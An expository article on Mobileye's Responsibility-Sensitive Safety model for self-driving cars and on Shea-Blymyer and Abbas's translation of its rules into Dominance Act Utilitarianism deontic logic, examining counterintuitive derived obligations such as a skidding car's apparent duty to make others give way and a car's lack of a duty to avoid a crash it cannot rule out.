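# Counterintuitive obligations in formal safety rules for autonomous vehicles

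## The safety rules and the logic of obligation

A formal safety rule for an autonomous vehicle states in mathematics or logic what the vehicle must, may and must not do in traffic. "Keep a safe distance" becomes an inequality relating distance to speed, and "do not cut in recklessly" becomes a formula with a symbol for obligation. Engineers write rules this way because a computer can check them while the car is moving, and because people can prove theorems about them, for example that cars never collide if they all obey a given rule.

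Rules in this form also have unstated consequences, some of which look wrong. On one formal reading of the right-of-way rule, a car that skids into a junction acquires a duty to make every other driver give way to it. On one reading of the rule against rear-end collisions, a car has no duty to avoid a crash that it cannot rule out. A result like this may mean that the rule is badly worded or that the logic misrepresents what a duty is. Sometimes the result is correct and only seems wrong at first.

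Many of the cases researchers have worked out concern one model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Two computer scientists found several of them when they translated part of RSS into a logic called Dominance Act Utilitarianism (DAU).

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) introduced RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* on behalf of Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance chips and software. They began by arguing that road testing is an impractical way to demonstrate safety. By their figures, human driving leads to a fatal accident about once in a million hours, and they expected the public to accept self-driving cars only at a rate a thousand times lower. Demonstrating that rate by driving alone would take on the order of a billion hours, or thirty billion miles, and a company would have to start again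 after every change to the software. They also doubted that simulation would solve the problem, because someone would first have to show that the simulator reproduces human reactions accurately, including reactions to odd manoeuvres that no earlier version of the software had tried.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is meant to be a model about which one can prove things. It cannot guarantee that the car will never be in an accident. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with traffic ahead, behind and on both sides, cannot stop the others from driving into it, and a car that had to avoid such positions could never leave the parking lot. RSS is based instead on the duty of care, a concept from tort law (the law of civil wrongs) that requires people to take reasonable care when they do things that could harm others. Human drivers meet this duty by making reasonable assumptions about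 how badly other people might drive. RSS turns those assumptions into numbers and is intended as one interpretation of the duty. Its more modest aim is that the car should never cause an accident and should be careful enough to make up for the reasonable mistakes of others.

They set three goals for their interpretation of the law. It has to be sound, meaning that it agrees with how people understand the law; as a further test of soundness, they wanted to prove that there would be no accidents if everybody followed it. It has to be useful, which rules out driving so defensively that the car confuses other drivers and blocks traffic. And it has to be efficiently verifiable, so that an engineer can prove that a given car follows it. Verification is hard because an action that looks harmless now may lead, much later, to an accident for which the car is to blame. Soundness and usefulness conflict,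 because a model that accounts for more bad driving covers more of real traffic but makes the car drive more timidly.

The model grows out of five rules, which in plain words are these:

1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Let others give you the right of way; do not take it.
4. Be careful where you cannot see well.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, you must.

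Most learner drivers hear similar rules. The third is perhaps the least obvious. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues illustrate it with a car stuck in a junction while its light is red. Crossing traffic has a green light, but an approaching car that has room to brake must still brake. Mobileye's web page on RSS illustrates the fifth rule with an object that suddenly appears in the car's path. The car must veer into the next lane, whatever the lane markings, provided it hits nobody there.

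### The safe distance

The five rules are stated informally. The mathematics begins with how far the ego vehicle (the car whose duties are under discussion) must stay behind another car in a single lane.

The answer comes from a worst case. The car in front brakes as hard as the model allows for. The ego vehicle takes a moment to respond, and during that moment it is, at worst, still accelerating. Then it brakes, though only at a moderate rate. The safe distance is the smallest gap that still prevents a crash when all this happens at once:

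d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / (2b) − w² / (2B)

Here v is the speed of the rear car and w is the speed of the front car. The rear car's response time is ρ (rho), and a is the greatest acceleration it may reach during that time. The minimum braking the rear car must apply afterwards is b, and B is the assumed maximum braking of the front car. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

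Each term is a distance. The rear car travels v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² before it starts to brake, by which time its speed has risen to v + a·ρ. The third term is the distance it needs to stop from that speed. The formula then subtracts the distance the front car travels before it stops.

Suppose two cars both travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 s, then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 15.4 m before it brakes, reaches 31.5 m/s, and needs another 124.0 m to stop. The front car stops within 56.3 m, so the safe distance is about 83 m.

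That is more than the 60 m that the familiar two-second rule gives at this speed. But the result depends heavily on the input values. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, an introduction to RSS for logicians, quotes a response time of 0.3 s and an acceleration of 2 m/s² as example values. With the same braking rates, these reduce the distance to about 70 m. If the rear car has to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the original 83 m shrinks to about 42. If the model allowed for a front car that can stop dead, the last term would vanish, the ego vehicle would have to treat every car ahead as stationary, and the gap would grow to 139 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that normal traffic could not flow under that assumption. They want regulators to set the values, because the values determine what a driver may assume about everyone else. The formula also presupposes that b is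 smaller than B, an assumption that Hasuo calls crucial. Without it, a gap that satisfies the formula can still end in a crash.

### Dangerous situations, proper responses and the proof

Two cars driving side by side in neighbouring lanes can be safe even though they have no lengthwise gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore use similar reasoning to define a sideways safe distance as well. It must be large enough to leave a small margin between the cars even if both accelerate sideways towards each other as hard as the model allows throughout the response time, and then brake their sideways motion. A situation is dangerous when two cars are closer than the safe distance both lengthwise and sideways.

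In a dangerous situation, the cars must carry out what RSS calls the proper response. A car that has come too close to the one ahead may do anything during the response time except accelerate by more than a. After that, it must brake by at least b until the gap is safe again. If it is already standing still, it may not set off. The front car's only duty is not to brake harder than B. Cars that have come too close sideways must stop their sideways motion once the response time is over, and then not move any nearer. Which response applies depends on which safe distance the cars lost last. If they were driving abreast and one drifted over, both must make the sideways response. If they were driving in line and the gap closed, the rear car must make the lengthwise one.

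RSS extends the scheme to the remaining rules. At a junction one route has priority, and a driver on the other route must be able to stop before entering the priority route. To formalise the fifth rule, the model adds a duty to take evasive action when another car fails to respond properly. The ego vehicle must then look for a manoeuvre that would avoid the collision if the other car carried on as before. The manoeuvre is legal only if, at its start, it respects the proper response towards every other road user, so this duty takes priority over the duty to compensate for another driver's mistake. Limited visibility is harder to handle, because a car that had to assume every hidden spot conceals a vehicle at the worst possible speed would hardly move. Here too the model has to restrict what the car must assume.

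All these duties hold between pairs of cars. The ego vehicle works out its proper response to each other road user separately, then applies the strictest one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this calculation star-shaped, since the lines run from the ego vehicle to each of its neighbours. It requires little computation, because ten neighbours take ten calculations and the car doesn't have to consider how they might interact. The method works because the chosen duties can all be met at once. In a single lane, each car ahead sets an upper limit on the ego vehicle's acceleration, and obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. The only lower limit is the duty not to brake harder than B, and as long as b is smaller than B, the car can satisfy this limit and the upper ones together. A slightly different set of duties could contradict one another, and the car would then have to consider all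 the traffic together, which would take much more computation and require a new kind of proof.

The theorem behind RSS is that if every car on the road always responds properly, no two cars ever collide. The proof is by induction over time and considers the cars in pairs. Two cars cannot touch without first being too close both lengthwise and sideways, so a dangerous situation precedes every crash. The induction starts from a moment when the pair is not in danger, which always exists because no car may set off into a dangerous situation. If danger never arises after that, the pair never collides. If it does arise, the gap that has just become unsafe is, at that instant, exactly the safe distance, which is by definition long enough for the proper response to prevent a crash. The cars respond until they are at a safe distance again or have stopped closing in on each other. They then either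 stay apart for good or reach another moment without danger, from which the argument repeats. Since a car's duties towards its various neighbours never conflict, the result for a single pair extends to all pairs together.

Hasuo describes the technique in the language of program verification. An RSS rule consists of a condition and a response, and whenever the condition holds, the response will work. The car can check the condition from present positions and speeds, so it can establish in advance that the response will work.

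The theorem holds only if everyone follows the rules and real conditions stay within the assumed values. If one car follows the rules and the others don't, the guarantee is narrower. That car will not run into the one ahead, provided the one ahead neither reverses nor brakes harder than B. Other cars may still hit it, but its compliance offers a defence, because, as Hasuo notes, the rules also help settle liability after a crash by assigning it to whoever broke them.

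### RSS in 2025 and 2026

Mobileye sells driving systems that use RSS. Its annual report for 2025 describes RSS as the model that constrains the driving decisions of SuperVision, a system that steers, brakes and changes lanes while the human driver watches the road. The company had delivered more than 350,000 of these systems by the end of that year. It is also building RSS into Surround ADAS, a simpler motorway system; Chauffeur, which lets the driver look away; and Drive, which is meant for driverless vehicles. Popa (2026), in *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027*, reported that the company, until now a supplier, intends to run its own robotaxi service in an American city.

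The software that chooses the manoeuvres has changed since 2017. According to the annual report, Mobileye now trains its driving policy by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error in a simulated world. Mobileye's description of its newer designs also includes a model that combines vision and language to interpret unusual scenes and advise the planner, but does not control the car. Safety-critical control stays under what the company calls "formal safety layers". At the CES trade show in 2025, Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive and a co-author of RSS, listed RSS as the answer to planning errors, such as misjudging what another driver intends, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025*. In such a design the rules limit what a learned driver can do, so an odd consequence of the rules restricts the car however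 well the learned part drives.

RSS has also influenced standards. A Chinese industry standard from 2019 bases its definitions of minimum safe distance, dangerous situation and proper response on RSS. Hasuo cited the work on IEEE 2846 as a notable example of this influence. The IEEE, an engineers' association, published that standard in 2022. It covers the assumptions about other road users that a safety model has to consider, and it does not require anyone to adopt RSS.

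### Why "ought" is not "necessarily"

Mobileye published RSS as a set of equations and definitions. The rules are not written in a formal logic, so a program cannot derive their consequences from them as published. In *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020) set out to express the rules in a logic, and they first had to choose which one to use.

People who verify vehicle software mostly use temporal logics, which can express that something always holds or will happen eventually. These belong to the family of alethic logics, the logics of necessity and possibility. Translating a duty such as "the car ought to stop at the stop sign" into these logics as "necessarily, the car stops at the stop sign" fails, because it means that the car stops in every possible course of events. As Shea-Blymyer (2021) observes of this example in *Deontic Logic for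 Normative Autonomous Systems*, nobody could then ever violate the norm. Real duties can be violated, for instance when the brakes fail or when stopping would be more dangerous than continuing.

The translation causes another problem once a duty has been broken. In an alethic logic, "necessarily p" and "not p" contradict each other, and anything follows from a contradiction. This leaves no sensible way to ask what a car should do after it has broken a duty, which may be the most pressing question for an engineer.

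Shea-Blymyer and Abbas distinguish four statements that a suitable logic has to keep apart. "The car *will* change lanes" may be true because the car is about to slide on a wet patch. "The car *can* change lanes" does not mean that it does. "The car *sees to it that* it changes lanes" means that the change is its own doing. "The car *ought to* change lanes" may be true even if the car stays in its lane.

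Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. The philosopher Georg von Wright gave it its modern symbolic form in 1951. In the standard version, something ought to be the case if it is true in every ideal world. Duties can still be broken in the actual world, which need not be ideal, but this version doesn't represent who is supposed to do what. The philosopher John Horty later developed DAU, which adds agents, their choices and time. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas chose DAU because it has a separate expression for each of their four statements.

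### Dominance Act Utilitarianism on a small tree

In DAU, time branches, so several futures are possible at any moment. A history is one complete future, which follows a single branch without end. Suppose the ego vehicle is following another car closely. It can brake gently or hold its speed, and the driver ahead can brake hard or drive on, which makes four histories. Each history has a value, a number that measures how good it is.

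| | Car ahead brakes hard | Car ahead drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle brakes | h1: no crash, value 8 | h2: no crash, value 9 |
| Ego vehicle holds its speed | h3: crash, value 0 | h4: no crash, but still too close, value 7 |

The values come from whoever builds the model, and all agents share them. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas justify this by pointing to RSS, in which all cars follow the same rules to avoid collisions.

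An *action* is the set of histories that remain possible once the agent has acted. Braking is the set {h1, h2}, and holding speed is the set {h3, h4}. The ego vehicle's action determines the row, and the rest of the traffic determines the column.

An agent *sees to it that* A if A is true in every history that its action leaves open, so that nothing the others do can prevent A. In symbols this is [α cstit: A], where α is the agent and the "c" is for the logician Brian Chellas. By braking, the ego vehicle sees to it that there is no crash. There is no crash in h4 either, but only because of what the other driver does. The ego vehicle has not seen to it, because holding its speed also left h3 open.

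Under this definition, the ego vehicle sees to anything that is true in all four histories, such as the sun setting this evening, no matter what it does. Horty's logic therefore has a stricter operator, [α dstit: A]. An agent *deliberately sees to it that* A if its action guarantees A and A was not bound to be true anyway. When the ego vehicle brakes, it deliberately sees to it that there is no crash, because h3 was a real possibility. It does not deliberately see to the sunset, which was bound to happen. "Deliberately" does not imply intention here, since an agent in this logic needs only a choice of actions, not a mind. The same operator is used to define refraining. An agent refrains from A by seeing to it that it does not deliberately see to A.

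What the agent ought to do depends on how the actions compare in each column of the table. If the car ahead brakes hard, braking is worth 8 and holding speed 0. If it drives on, braking is worth 9 and holding speed 7. Braking is better in both cases, so in Horty's term it dominates holding speed. An *optimal action* is one that no other available action dominates, and here braking is the only one. When several histories share a cell, every history of the better action has to be at least as good as every history of the worse one.

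In the central definition, an agent α *ought to see to it that* A, written ⊙[α cstit: A], if every one of its optimal actions guarantees A. In the example, the ego vehicle ought to see to it that there is no crash. This obligation holds at the moment of choice whichever history then unfolds, so it also holds in h3, where the car keeps its speed and crashes. In h3 the car therefore violates an obligation it had, which the translation by "necessarily" could not express.

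The logic also handles what a car ought to do after it has violated an obligation. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas describe a car behind a slower one that can stay in its lane or pull out into the path of oncoming traffic. Staying is the better choice, so it ought not to pull out. If it does so anyway, its best new option is to return to its lane, so it now ought to do that, within two time steps in their model. This obligation follows without a special rule for cars that have already violated one. The logic also produces obligations that nobody intended, because everything that the optimal actions guarantee becomes obligatory, including side effects. If the brake lights come on whenever the ego vehicle brakes, then a vehicle that ought to brake also ought to see to it that its brake lights come on. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give the example of a limit on the motor's energy consumption, which becomes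 an obligation merely because the best action happens to keep to it.

Small changes in the values can change the outcome. If a designer who values steady progress raises h4 from 7 to 10, braking is still far better when the car ahead brakes hard, by 8 to 0, but holding speed is now better when it drives on, by 10 to 9. Neither action dominates, so both are optimal. Since holding speed does not rule out a crash, the car no longer has a duty to see to it that there is no crash. Dominance does not depend on how much is at stake in each column or how probable each column is, so it makes no difference that the car risks eight points to gain one.

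An agent has *permission* to see to it that A unless it ought to see to it that not-A. The ego vehicle may not hold its speed under the original values, but it may when h4 is 10. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas describe permission as the agent's being able to ensure A without violating a duty, but the definition is weaker. It requires only an optimal action that leaves A possible. Under either set of values, the ego vehicle therefore has permission to see to it that the car ahead drives on, although no action of its own could bring this about.

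A *conditional ought* compares only the histories in which the condition is true. Suppose h4 stays at 10 and the condition is that the car ahead brakes hard. Then only the left column counts, where braking is better by 8 to 0, so under this condition the ego vehicle ought to see to it that there is no crash. Under the condition that the car ahead drives on, it ought to hold its speed. This differs from saying "if the car ahead brakes hard, then the ego vehicle ought to avoid a crash", because the ought inside that if-sentence still ranges over all four histories, and we have just seen that it then yields no such duty.

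Under these definitions, an agent in DAU ought to do only what it can guarantee, and a good chance of success is not enough. Horty proved that an agent with finitely many actions always has at least one optimal action. If the agent ought to see to it that A, that optimal action guarantees A. Shea-Blymyer considers it a flaw that the logic cannot properly express duties nobody can fulfil, since people seem to reason about such duties without difficulty. The survey's example is a rule that holiday cottages should have no fence, but that any fence should at least be white. Even if every cottage had a fence and the first part of the rule could no longer be met, an owner would still see the point of the rule and paint the fence white.

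### The part of RSS that went into the logic

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, both at Oregon State University, translated part of RSS into DAU in 2020 and revised the translation in *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021). In the revised version, they cover the first three rules and leave out the fourth and fifth, on limited visibility and avoidable crashes, as too vague to formalise. They add a sixth rule, based on the RSS text's remarks on usefulness, that lets a car change lanes without waiting for a perfect gap.

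Translated, the second rule is that the ego vehicle ought to see to it that always, if a cut-in happens, reckless or not, it is not a reckless one. ("Always" comes from CTL*, a standard logic of branching time that DAU uses for statements about the future.) By propositional logic, this reduces to a duty never to cut in recklessly. The formula doesn't define what makes a cut-in reckless, whereas in RSS the safe distances would determine it.

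Shea-Blymyer and Abbas omit such details on purpose, because they want results that do not depend on the equations of motion. In a typical self-driving car, they argue, one component decides whether to change lanes and another works out the steering and braking, and their analysis concerns the component that decides. They also do not try to capture traffic law in general. They provide a model-checking algorithm, which takes a model of a car's controller and determines whether that controller has a given duty. They treat this as a separate question from whether the controller fulfills the duty, and they want designers to answer it before they build anything.

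The rules that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas left out show what this abstraction loses. The one-sentence version of the fifth rule is vague, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also define the rule mathematically, using legal evasive manoeuvres and a prediction of what the other car will do. That definition consists almost entirely of positions, speeds and accelerations, which the DAU version does not represent. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas put the wording of the rules into logic, so an unwelcome duty that follows from their formulas does not by itself show that a car running on the RSS equations would have the same duty.

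## A skidding car obliged to make others yield

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tried twice to express the third rule of RSS, "right-of-way is given, not taken", in DAU. They dropped their first formula because they took it to imply that a car sliding into a junction on a wet road ought to make every other driver give way to it, which they found unreasonable. Their second formula sounds more modest, but it is nearly the same as the first in this respect, and it is doubtful whether either formula gives the car such a duty.

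### Staying out, or being let through

They begin by defining what it means to take the right of way. Let p stand for "the ego vehicle drives through the conflict region", the patch of road where its path crosses the paths of others. Let G stand for "every other car gives way to the ego vehicle". (G is an abbreviation; Shea-Blymyer and Abbas write a separate statement for each of the other cars.) The ego vehicle takes the right of way if p is true and G is false. Under the original rule, every car α ought to see to it that this does not happen:

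⊙[α cstit: ¬(p ∧ ¬G)]

The part after the colon is equivalent to ¬p ∨ G, which means that the car does not proceed or everyone gives way to it. A car can therefore comply by staying out of the junction, which it can normally do on its own, or by going through after the others have let it, which depends on them. This works well in ordinary traffic because a driver at a give-way line who cannot tell what the others will do can always wait.

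The difficulty arises when the car can no longer stay out. For this case Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove a short proposition:

*If an agent ought to see to it that A or B, and A is false in every history still open, then the agent ought to see to it that B.*

This is true because the agent ought to see to it that A or B, so at least one of the two is true in every history that an optimal action leaves open. A is false in all of these histories, so B is true in all of them. Every optimal action therefore guarantees B, which means that the agent ought to see to it that B.

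Reasoning like this is often harmless. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas mention a person who ought to visit an ill relative today or tomorrow. If the person doesn't visit today, they ought to go tomorrow.

When the proposition is applied to the sliding car, ¬p is false in every history still open, because all of them take the car through the junction. Only G remains, so the car ought to see to it that everyone else gives way. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas object that the car has no control over whether others give way.

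### Does the sliding car have this duty?

The proposition's first premise, that the car cannot stay out, holds because the car is sliding. The second premise is that the car still has the original duty, ¬p ∨ G, during the slide. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas do not check this second premise, and it is usually false in DAU.

The reason is that an agent in DAU ought to do only what it can guarantee. In *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, van Berkel and Lyon (2026) call this principle "ought implies ability", one of ten readings of "ought implies can" that they distinguish. DAU also assumes that agents are independent, meaning that one agent's action never removes a choice that another agent has at the same moment (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020 version, appendix).

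Suppose the car is sliding and at least one other driver is free to stop or drive on. Whatever the sliding car does, there remains a history in which that driver drives on, making p true and G false. No action of the sliding car guarantees ¬p ∨ G, so the car has no duty to see to it. The original rule has therefore lapsed, and the proposition cannot be used to derive an odd obligation from it.

A small example makes this concrete. The sliding car can sound its horn or stay silent, and one other driver is approaching.

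| | Other driver stops | Other driver drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding car sounds its horn | no crash, value 8 | crash after a warning, value 1 |
| Sliding car stays silent | no crash, value 7 | crash without warning, value 0 |

Sounding the horn is better in both columns, so it is the only optimal action. The car therefore has a duty to sound its horn, which is roughly what one would want of a car in this position. It has no duty to make the other driver stop, because sounding the horn does not guarantee that the driver will.

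The objection would be stronger against a logic with a weaker notion of "can". Of the readings van Berkel and Lyon list, one requires only that an outcome be free of contradiction, and another only that it could actually come about. The other drivers could all stop, so under either reading a skidding car could still have a duty to make them stop. Van Berkel and Lyon consider such readings too weak because they ignore the agent. A lunar eclipse can also come about, but nobody should have a duty to produce one.

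Even DAU has exceptions. If every other car at the junction has broken down, G is true in every history, so the sliding car ought to see to it that everyone gives way, and it fulfils this duty whatever it does. Van Berkel and Lyon point out that Horty's logic allows such empty duties, and that stricter readings of "can" exclude them by requiring that the outcome could also fail to occur. A second exception arises because agents are independent only in choices they make at the same moment, so an action now can limit what others can do a few seconds later. By swinging across both lanes, a car might leave the drivers behind it no option but to stop. If "giving way" includes stopping because the road is blocked, and if every optimal action had this result, the car would have a real duty to make others give way and could fulfil it.

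In most skids, the sliding car has no duty under rule 3. This seems right for a car that hits a patch of oil nobody could have seen. But the duty also lapses for a car that was going too fast on worn tyres, and in DAU that car can be at fault only for a choice it made while it could still slow down.

### The passive rule

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas replaced the original rule with one that they describe as more passive. Let g mean that the ego vehicle has been granted the right of way. Each car ought to see to it that, if it does not have this grant, it does not proceed:

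⊙[α cstit: □(¬g ⇒ ¬p)]

The symbol □ means "always". In the 2021 semantics, whether a plain statement such as p is true at a given moment doesn't depend on which history follows. The original rule has no "always", so on a strict reading, a car at any moment either already satisfies it or can do nothing about it. The passive rule covers the future, where the car still has choices.

Otherwise the rule has changed little. In this logic, "if not g, then not p" is equivalent to "g or not p". If g means that everyone gives way, this is the original rule with "always" in front. The formula does not specify that the car waits for permission, although the wording suggests it, because "if you have no permission, do not proceed" and "if you proceed, have permission" are the same condition.

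The same derivation therefore applies. If "g or not p" always holds, it holds when the car slides into the junction. Optimal actions that guarantee it at all times also guarantee it at that moment, so a car with the passive duty ought to see to it that at that moment it has the right of way or stays out. Since it cannot stay out, it follows from the proposition that it ought to see to it that it has the right of way. Giving g another meaning does not help much. If g means that the light is green, the sliding car ought to see to it that its light is green.

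The way to avoid the odd duty is also the same. The car cannot guarantee g, so it does not have the passive duty from which the odd one would follow. If the original rule needed a repair, the passive rule needs the same one.

The passive rule does worse in one respect, because a car can lack the duty well before any slide, when it could still reduce the risk by slowing down. A car has the duty only if one of its available actions guarantees that it will *never* enter a junction without permission. On a wet road, every way of approaching the junction may leave open some history in which the car slides in.

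The conditional ought of DAU looks like a better tool. One could require that, under the condition that the others have not given way, the car ought to see to it that it does not proceed. Permission then appears only in the condition, so the proposition cannot be used to derive that the car must bring it about. This duty also lapses for a car that is already sliding, but for a car that can still wait, it gives the intended result if the designer has valued waiting above pushing in.

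### Two older puzzles

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* describes Alf Ross's 1941 puzzle about obligations that contain "or". In standard deontic logic, if it is obligatory to mail a letter, it is also obligatory to mail it or burn it, so burning the letter seems to be a way of complying. DAU allows the same inference, because an action that guarantees A also guarantees "A or B".

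*A semantics for obligations* (2008) attributes the problem to being able to weaken any duty by adding any alternative, not to the word "or" itself. A duty to call an ambulance or give first aid after an accident is perfectly reasonable. The example also shows when it is safe to drop an alternative. If the telephone is dead, the bystander should give first aid, which was always a sensible way to comply and is something the bystander can do. In the right-of-way rule, the remaining alternative is up to other people.

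Ross's step could produce absurd duties when combined with the proposition about the sliding car. Suppose the duty to mail the letter continued after mailing had become impossible. One could weaken it to "mail or burn", cross out "mail" as impossible, and conclude that one ought to burn the letter. The same two steps would yield a duty to do anything at all. DAU avoids this because the duty to mail lapses once mailing is impossible, so the weakened duty no longer follows from it. Keeping the sliding car's old duty would therefore require blocking one of the two steps.

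Van der Torre and Tan take that route for a related puzzle by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in which one alternative is forbidden rather than impossible. One would like to conclude "you ought to do f" from "you ought to do f or m" and "you ought not to do m". They let a reasoner combine duties and then weaken the result, but not weaken a duty and then combine it with others. This preserves van Fraassen's inference without letting a reasoner introduce a new alternative along the way.

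The other puzzle concerns what to do after breaking a duty. In Roderick Chisholm's version, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He does not go. These four statements seem consistent, but in standard deontic logic the first two imply that Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming, and the last two imply that he ought not to.

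The sliding car fits the same pattern. It ought to stay out of the junction, and if it stays out, it ought not to sound its horn. If it does not stay out, it ought to sound its horn. It does not stay out. In standard deontic logic, these four statements again lead to a contradiction.

One answer is to keep track of when each duty applies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* discusses a person who ought to keep a promise, and ought to apologise if they break it. The duty to apologise begins once it is settled that the person will not keep the promise, so the two duties apply at different times. The revised version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* has a matching principle, under which a conditional duty becomes unconditional only if its condition is settled.

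DAU satisfies this principle because a condition that is true in every open history doesn't change how the actions compare. Before the slide, the car ought to stay out and not sound its horn. Once the slide is certain, it ought to sound its horn, so it never has both duties at the same time.

Both right-of-way formulas contain only two alternatives, staying out or having everyone give way. Neither includes a duty specifically for a car that cannot stay out, so only the second alternative can satisfy the proposition in that case. A designer who wants sliding cars to warn others or steer for the widest gap has to express this through the values of the histories or in a separate rule.

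### A duty for the whole group

The passive rule tells cars when not to go. If nobody ever gives way, every car can obey it by standing still, and traffic stops for good. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore add a second part to rule 3, that some car is given the right of way:

⊙[Agents cstit: g₁ ∨ g₂ ∨ …]

Here g₁ means that the first car has the right of way, g₂ means that the second car has it, and so on. The duty belongs to all the cars together. A group action consists of one action by each car, and the group ought to see to whatever all its optimal actions guarantee.

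Such a duty need not fall on any single car. Suppose two cars meet at a junction without signs.

| | Second car waits | Second car goes |
|---|---|---|
| First car waits | standstill, value 2 | second car passes, value 10 |
| First car goes | first car passes, value 10 | crash, value 0 |

In the two best joint actions, each worth 10, exactly one car passes, so the group ought to see to it that exactly one car passes. For each car, going is better if the other waits, and waiting is better if the other goes. Neither action dominates, so each car has no duty to go and no duty to wait, and neither driver can tell from the group's duty whether to go or wait.

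In 2020, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas left open what the group's duty implies for its members. That question has its own literature, including *The irreducibility of collective obligations* by Allard Tamminga and Frank Hindriks, which *A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments* (2026) cites.

The formula for the group is also too weak for its purpose. It requires that some car have the right of way, but not that this car use it. Two drivers who wave each other on have each given the other the right of way, so they satisfy both parts of rule 3 even if both keep waiting, or if both go and collide. To exclude these cases, the formula would have to require that exactly one of the cars whose paths cross goes through at a time.

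### How RSS treats the car in the junction

RSS needs no group duty at ordinary junctions because it sets route priority in advance. At traffic lights, a route with a green light has priority over one with a red light. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues don't automatically blame the car that had the red light for a crash, because it may have been stuck in the junction as another car approached on green.

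The approaching car must brake because of how RSS defines a safe distance. The stuck car can no longer stop short of the priority route, so priority alone does not make the distance safe. The next test is whether one car is in front of the other. The stuck car is ahead of the approaching car on its route, so the approaching car must treat it like any stationary car in its lane. At 14 m/s (about 50 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of 3 m/s² and braking of 4 m/s², the approaching car needs a gap of about 37 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply the same idea to pedestrians. If somebody without priority steps into the road at a safe distance, cars must brake and let the person pass.

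A different clause applies to a car without priority that is still sliding towards the junction. Before it lost its grip, it could have stopped in time, so the two cars were at a safe distance because of priority. Once that distance is lost, the car with priority may drive normally and the other must brake, which the sliding car fails to do as required. The fifth rule then requires the car with priority to take evasive action if it legally can.

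RSS thus leaves avoiding the crash to the driver who can still act. The sliding car has no duty to make anyone yield, but it still has a duty to brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues hold a car responsible for an accident if it did not respond properly, with no exception for a car that was physically unable to. They allow different parameter values for wet roads, ice and snow. If the surface permits braking of only 2 m/s², the car in the example has to start responding 67 m before the junction instead of 37 m. A car that slides into the junction because it relied on the dry-road value is responsible, which seems fair. A car that meets ice nobody could have detected is also responsible, which is harsher than DAU, where the duty would have lapsed.

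The original rule in DAU can produce the same division of labour if it also applies to the approaching driver, who then ought to stay out of the junction unless everyone gives way. Assuming that a car which cannot help proceeding does not count as giving way, "everyone gives way" is now the impossible alternative. The rule that seemed to give the sliding car an absurd duty therefore gives the approaching driver a sensible one, to stay out, which a driver with enough room to brake can fulfil. If there is not enough room, both cars cannot avoid entering the junction, and rule 3 gives neither of them a duty.

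## A car with no duty to avoid a crash it cannot rule out

A sliding car has no duty under rule 3 because it has lost control. A car in full control can lack a duty under rule 1, "do not hit someone from behind", for a similar reason. Even on a dry road, with good brakes and a sensible gap, it cannot guarantee that it will never hit the car ahead, which might stop instantly or roll backwards. The most obvious translation of rule 1 into DAU therefore gives this car no duty to avoid the crash.

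### Avoiding a crash and refraining from one

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas translate rule 1 in two ways. Let φ mean "the ego vehicle collides with the car ahead". Under the *avoidance duty*, the ego vehicle ought to see to it that no such collision happens:

⊙[α cstit: ¬φ]

Under the *refraining duty*, it ought to see to it that it does not deliberately see to a collision:

⊙[α cstit: ¬[α dstit: φ]]

A car counts as deliberately seeing to a collision only if its action guarantees a collision that could have been avoided. It therefore counts as refraining if its action leaves some chance of safety, or if a collision is certain whatever it does.

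Suppose the ego vehicle is so close and so fast that every history still open contains a collision. None of its actions guarantees safety, so the avoidance duty lapses. The refraining duty continues, but the car fulfils it whatever it does. Neither version of rule 1 therefore gives the car a reason to choose one action over another, though a duty to brake hard may follow from the designer's values if the designer prefers a gentle impact to a violent one.

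More often, a crash is possible but not certain. In the next example, the ego vehicle can keep a safe distance, follow too closely or drive into the car ahead. The driver ahead may keep driving, brake normally or stop suddenly.

| | Car ahead drives on | Car ahead brakes normally | Car ahead stops dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle keeps a safe distance | no crash, value 9 | no crash, value 8 | crash, value 1 |
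| Ego vehicle follows too closely | no crash, value 7 | crash, value 0 | crash, value 0 |
| Ego vehicle drives into the car ahead | crash, value 0 | crash, value 0 | crash, value 0 |

Keeping a safe distance is best in every column, so it is the only optimal action. But the car ahead might stop dead, so keeping a safe distance does not guarantee avoiding a crash, and the car therefore has no duty to avoid one. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas write that in cases like this the car will repeatedly violate the rule in a trivial way. By their definitions, however, the car never has the duty, so it does not violate it.

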